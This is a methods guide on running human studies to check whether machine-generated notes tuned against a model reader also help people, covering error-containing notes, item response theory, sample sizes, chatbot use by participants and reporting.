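Some of the notes should contain errors. If all of them are accurate, a person who believes every word does as well as one who reads critically. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this by making half the solutions incorrect. They also left out problems that the model always or never solved (about a third in each round), so their results apply to problems the model sometimes solves.

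Buçinca and colleagues made their simulated system wrong on a quarter of the plates. One kind of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the system had recognised. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Explanation | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Similar plates | 78 | 63 |
| List of ingredients | 81 | 48 |

Overall, the two kinds of explanation did about equally well. They differed clearly only when the system was wrong, so a study with only correct recommendations would not have shown this. Which kind is better depends on how often the system is wrong. By these figures, the similar plates are better if it is wrong more than one time in six. If it is wrong only 2% of the time, the list of ingredients is better by about 2.6 points, although its lead with correct recommendations could be due to chance.

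The developer could put the same false figure into all three sets of notes, such as a profit that doesn't match the revenue and costs beside it. The developer should tell participants beforehand that the notes may contain mistakes, and give them the corrections afterwards. The developer can then report scores for accurate and inaccurate notes separately, and weight them by how often the generator actually makes such errors.

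Testing notes from several points in training also helps. If the final notes give people no gain over the untuned ones, training may never have helped people, or it may have helped at first and then undone the benefit as the generator adapted to its model reader. Only a test of earlier versions can distinguish these cases, and in the second the developer could use an earlier version. Kirchner and colleagues tested the correctness-only prover after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. People should see the versions in random order, not in training order as in that experiment's pilot.

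### Separating a text's difficulty from its reader's skill

Random assignment balances skill well between arms of hundreds of people, but not between individual texts with a few readers each. About seven people tried each plan in Planorama, so a bad plan could look good because capable people happened to get it.

Balepur and colleagues deal with this using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. In Planorama, an item is a question combined with one of its two plans. The chance of a correct answer is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

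chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−discrimination × (skill − difficulty)))

When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Discrimination sets how sharply the chance rises with skill. Here are the chances for two people and two plans for the same question, with a discrimination of 1:

| | Plan A (difficulty −0.5) | Plan B (difficulty 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Person with skill 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
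| Person with skill −0.5 | 50% | 27% |

If only less skilled people get plan A and only more skilled people get plan B, the plans could both have a 50% success rate even though A is better for everyone. The model can correct for this because it also estimates each person's skill from their other answers. Both items contain the same question, so any difference in difficulty comes from the plans. Balepur and colleagues therefore treat the plan in the more difficult item as less helpful.

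A separate equation covers time, using only correct answers:

average log(time) = base + time discrimination × (difficulty − skill)

If the base corresponds to 60 seconds and the time discrimination is 0.5, the more skilled person typically takes 36 seconds with plan A and 60 with plan B. Both equations use the same underlying difficulty, rescaled for each, so a plan can score better through accuracy, speed or both.

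The average time people take to answer correctly can mislead on its own. If good notes help slow readers who would otherwise have failed, those readers' times raise the average, and the notes seem to slow people down. The share of questions that people answer correctly within a set time, such as one minute, doesn't have this problem.

The researchers also fitted the model to the first 80% of each person's attempts and tested it on the rest. It predicted accuracy almost as well on the later attempts as on those it was fitted to, but it predicted time much less well. They reached the same conclusions about preferences and helpfulness with simple averages, so averages should be enough to compare whole arms. Item response theory is more useful for ranking individual notes.

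### How many people

Suppose people answer 60% of questions correctly with the untuned notes, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 65%. A usual target is 80% power, which means that if the rise is real, the study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If all the answers were independent, each arm would need

answers = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

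where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 reflects the 80% power and the usual 5% significance level. This gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,470 answers.

But answers from the same person aren't independent, because a good reader tends to get many questions right. If each person gives m answers and any two of them have a correlation of r, the developer has to multiply the required number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so each arm needs about 4,250 answers, or 213 people.

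The number depends heavily on the size of the gain:

| Rise to detect | Independent answers per arm | With 20 answers per person | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 62% | 9,330 | 27,060 | 1,354 |
| 60% to 65% | 1,470 | 4,250 | 213 |
| 60% to 70% | 350 | 1,020 | 52 |

Asking each person more questions does little to reduce the number of people needed. With 100 answers each instead of 20, the study would still need 160 people per arm to detect the five-point rise, and it would need at least about 147 however many questions each person answered.

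Giving each person untuned notes on one report and tuned notes on another could reduce the total number of people needed for those two arms from 426 to about 132, because each person's skill affects both scores and largely cancels out. The true number would be somewhat higher, because people can find one report harder than the other. This design also assumes that reading one set of notes doesn't change how people read the next.

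Suppose instead that the developer recruits only 28 people per arm, as many as in GuessWhich, and each answers 20 questions. If the tuned notes raise accuracy from 60% to 65%, the study has only about a 17% chance of finding a significant difference. If the two scores are equal, the tuned notes could still be anywhere from about 10 points worse to about 10 points better, so the study would rule out a very large gain but not a smaller, still useful one.

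A significant result from such a small study would also be suspect. The observed difference has to be nearly 10 points to reach significance, so if the true gain is 5 points, any significant estimate will be roughly double the true gain.

To conclude that the tuned notes don't help enough to matter, the developer should choose the smallest worthwhile gain in advance and check that the confidence interval lies below it. With 213 people per arm, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so equal scores would rule out a gain of 5. The developer should also fix the number of participants before the study starts, because someone who stops when the results look favourable can report a difference that would have shrunk with more data. Chattopadhyay and colleagues saw the averages for their two answering models move closer together as more data came in.

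### Participants who use chatbots

If participants paste the notes and questions into a chatbot, the human study becomes another test on a model. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured how common this is with a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something into every open-ended question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, and 84% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks.

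These are estimates, because Xu and Malkin couldn't check who had used a chatbot. Other figures vary with the method. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of participants in one Prolific study copied or pasted text, but many people do this for innocent reasons. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers said they had seen answers written by language models.

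Suppose the tuned notes raise a chatbot's score by 20 points but don't help people at all. If 8% of participants in each arm let a chatbot answer everything, the study will find an average gain of 1.6 points. If 84% do, it will find a gain of nearly 17 points, and the developer will conclude that the model's gain has carried over to people. GuessWhich and the food experiment both used Mechanical Turk before ChatGPT existed. A repeat on the same site today would be hard to trust because participants could have a chatbot answer for them.

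Chatbot users can also lower comprehension scores. In Xu and Malkin's survey, leading chatbots could answer a simple comprehension question correctly, but only 67% of participants flagged for suspected chatbot use did so, compared with 91% of the others. The researchers suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions.

Asking people not to use AI may reduce its use. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged 4 of 50 people without such a request and none of 50 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. The researchers estimated that at least 27.5% of participants there may still have used a chatbot, and 29% of responses were poor, such as "yes" in reply to an open-ended question.

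Unusual speed isn't a reliable sign either, because flagged participants tended to take longer than the others. People don't paste answers into a multiple-choice test, so the notes study should also record copying and include a few questions that need written answers. When Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball, most flagged participants described it as a sphere or spherical, and most others as round or a circle.

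The developer should decide in advance which participants to exclude, and report the results with and without those participants. Confusing notes might lead more people to use a chatbot, and excluding them would then remove different kinds of people from different arms of the study. Running some sessions in person would help check the online results.

### Ratings and substitute tasks

In Planorama, people's preferences were a poor guide to which plans helped them, so asking people which notes they prefer, though much cheaper, may not show which notes help. Buçinca and colleagues found the same problem with explanations. When people made their own decisions about the plates of food, 63% preferred the system that listed ingredients and 68% found it more helpful, although people were worse at overruling its mistakes than the other system's.

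The researchers also tested a common substitute for the real task by asking a different group of participants to use the explanation to predict what the system would decide. In this group, 62% preferred the similar plates, the opposite of the preference in the real task. Their accuracy was 64% with both kinds of explanation, so the substitute task also did not show which kind helped people notice errors. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

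They suggest that predicting the system's decision forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decision can ignore it. The notes study has the same weakness if participants have to find a given sentence in the notes or guess how a model would answer. If the audience will use the notes to answer questions, participants should too.

Asking people to think aloud may change how they read. When 11 people did the real food task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as in the substitute task. With so few people this could be chance, but it is a reason to hold interviews separately from the main study.

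Ratings are still worth collecting, since people may not use notes they dislike. In Planorama, people who compared the two plans before starting did about as well as people who didn't, so asking for an opinion first need not distort the performance results.

### Time limits, volunteers and dropouts

Time limits keep costs down, but they favour short texts, as the 45-second limit in the prover-verifier experiment may have done. The developer could base the limit on how long the audience normally spends on such a text, or give some participants a short limit and others a long one to see whether the ranking of the notes changes.

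Planorama recruited from university courses and online forums, which is convenient but leaves out most kinds of people. A test of notes written for patients should recruit patients. Planorama also let users attempt up to 300 questions, and the more skilled users tended to answer more, so they contributed more of the data. Giving each participant 20 questions avoids this.

People who leave early can bias the results. In GuessWhich, 77% of those who started a set of ten games finished it, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues discarded the unfinished sets. If one version of the notes frustrates weaker readers so much that they give up, it will look better than it is because the readers who remain are stronger. The developer should compare dropout rates between the groups reading each version. At least one analysis should include everyone who started, with unanswered questions counted as wrong.

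Removing inattentive participants needs similar care. Kirchner and colleagues removed contractors who did no better than chance, but if a text is so confusing that people can only guess, this rule removes the evidence that it confused them. Dessì and colleagues used easy control questions, which is safer. They also removed people who scored unusually low with the human captions, which probably raised the score for those captions a little.

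### Paying for it in stages

Planorama cost $4,000 for 4,388 attempts, or about 91 cents each. Some participants earned course credit instead of money, so paying everyone would have cost more. Small studies can be much cheaper. The 2022 captioning study paid 36 people $12.50 each, a total of $450.

The full notes study needs 852 people, 213 in each of four arms. If each works for half an hour at $15 an hour, the rate Xu and Malkin paid, the study would cost about $6,400 before the recruitment site's fees. That is affordable for one generator but not for every version a developer tries, since testing 20 versions with 213 people each would cost about $32,000.

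Before testing on people, the developer can use model readers to drop versions whose notes leak answers, make claims that the report doesn't support, or help none of several capable held-out models. But the developer shouldn't use the models to pick the best of the remaining versions, because models may rank them differently from people.

The developer next runs a pilot with about 30 people to find confusing questions, time the task and estimate roughly how many questions people get right. The pilot is too small to show which notes are better. Before running the main study with new participants, the developer decides how large a gain would justify using the tuned notes.

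It also helps to include one version that the models rejected, because if people do well with it, the screening is discarding useful notes. After several such studies, the developer will know how well the models' results predict people's results for this kind of text, and can decide how much to rely on the screening.

### Reporting the two gains together

The model and the people should answer the same questions with the same notes, including the notes with errors, and their results should appear side by side. Here are invented percentages of correct answers:

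| Reader | No notes | Untuned notes | Tuned notes | Human-written notes | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning reader | 45 | 62 | 84 | 70 | +22 |
| Held-out model | 43 | 60 | 70 | 69 | +10 |
| People | 41 | 60 | 63 | 66 | +3 (−0.5 to 6.5) |

The brackets give the 95% confidence interval for people, with 213 in each arm. The models' gains need intervals too. People scored 22 points higher with the tuned notes than with no notes, but 19 of those points were already there with the untuned notes. Their gain from tuning was about 14% of the tuning reader's, with an interval from slightly below zero to about 30%. People scored higher with the human-written notes, but the difference could be chance.

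The study's write-up should give the times for each arm, how many people dropped out or were excluded, and the results for accurate and inaccurate notes. Publishing the model's gain and people's gain for each of the 40 reports would let others check whether the notes that help the model most also help people most. With about 11 people per report in each arm, the figures for individual reports would be noisy, but a strong relationship across all 40 would still be visible.
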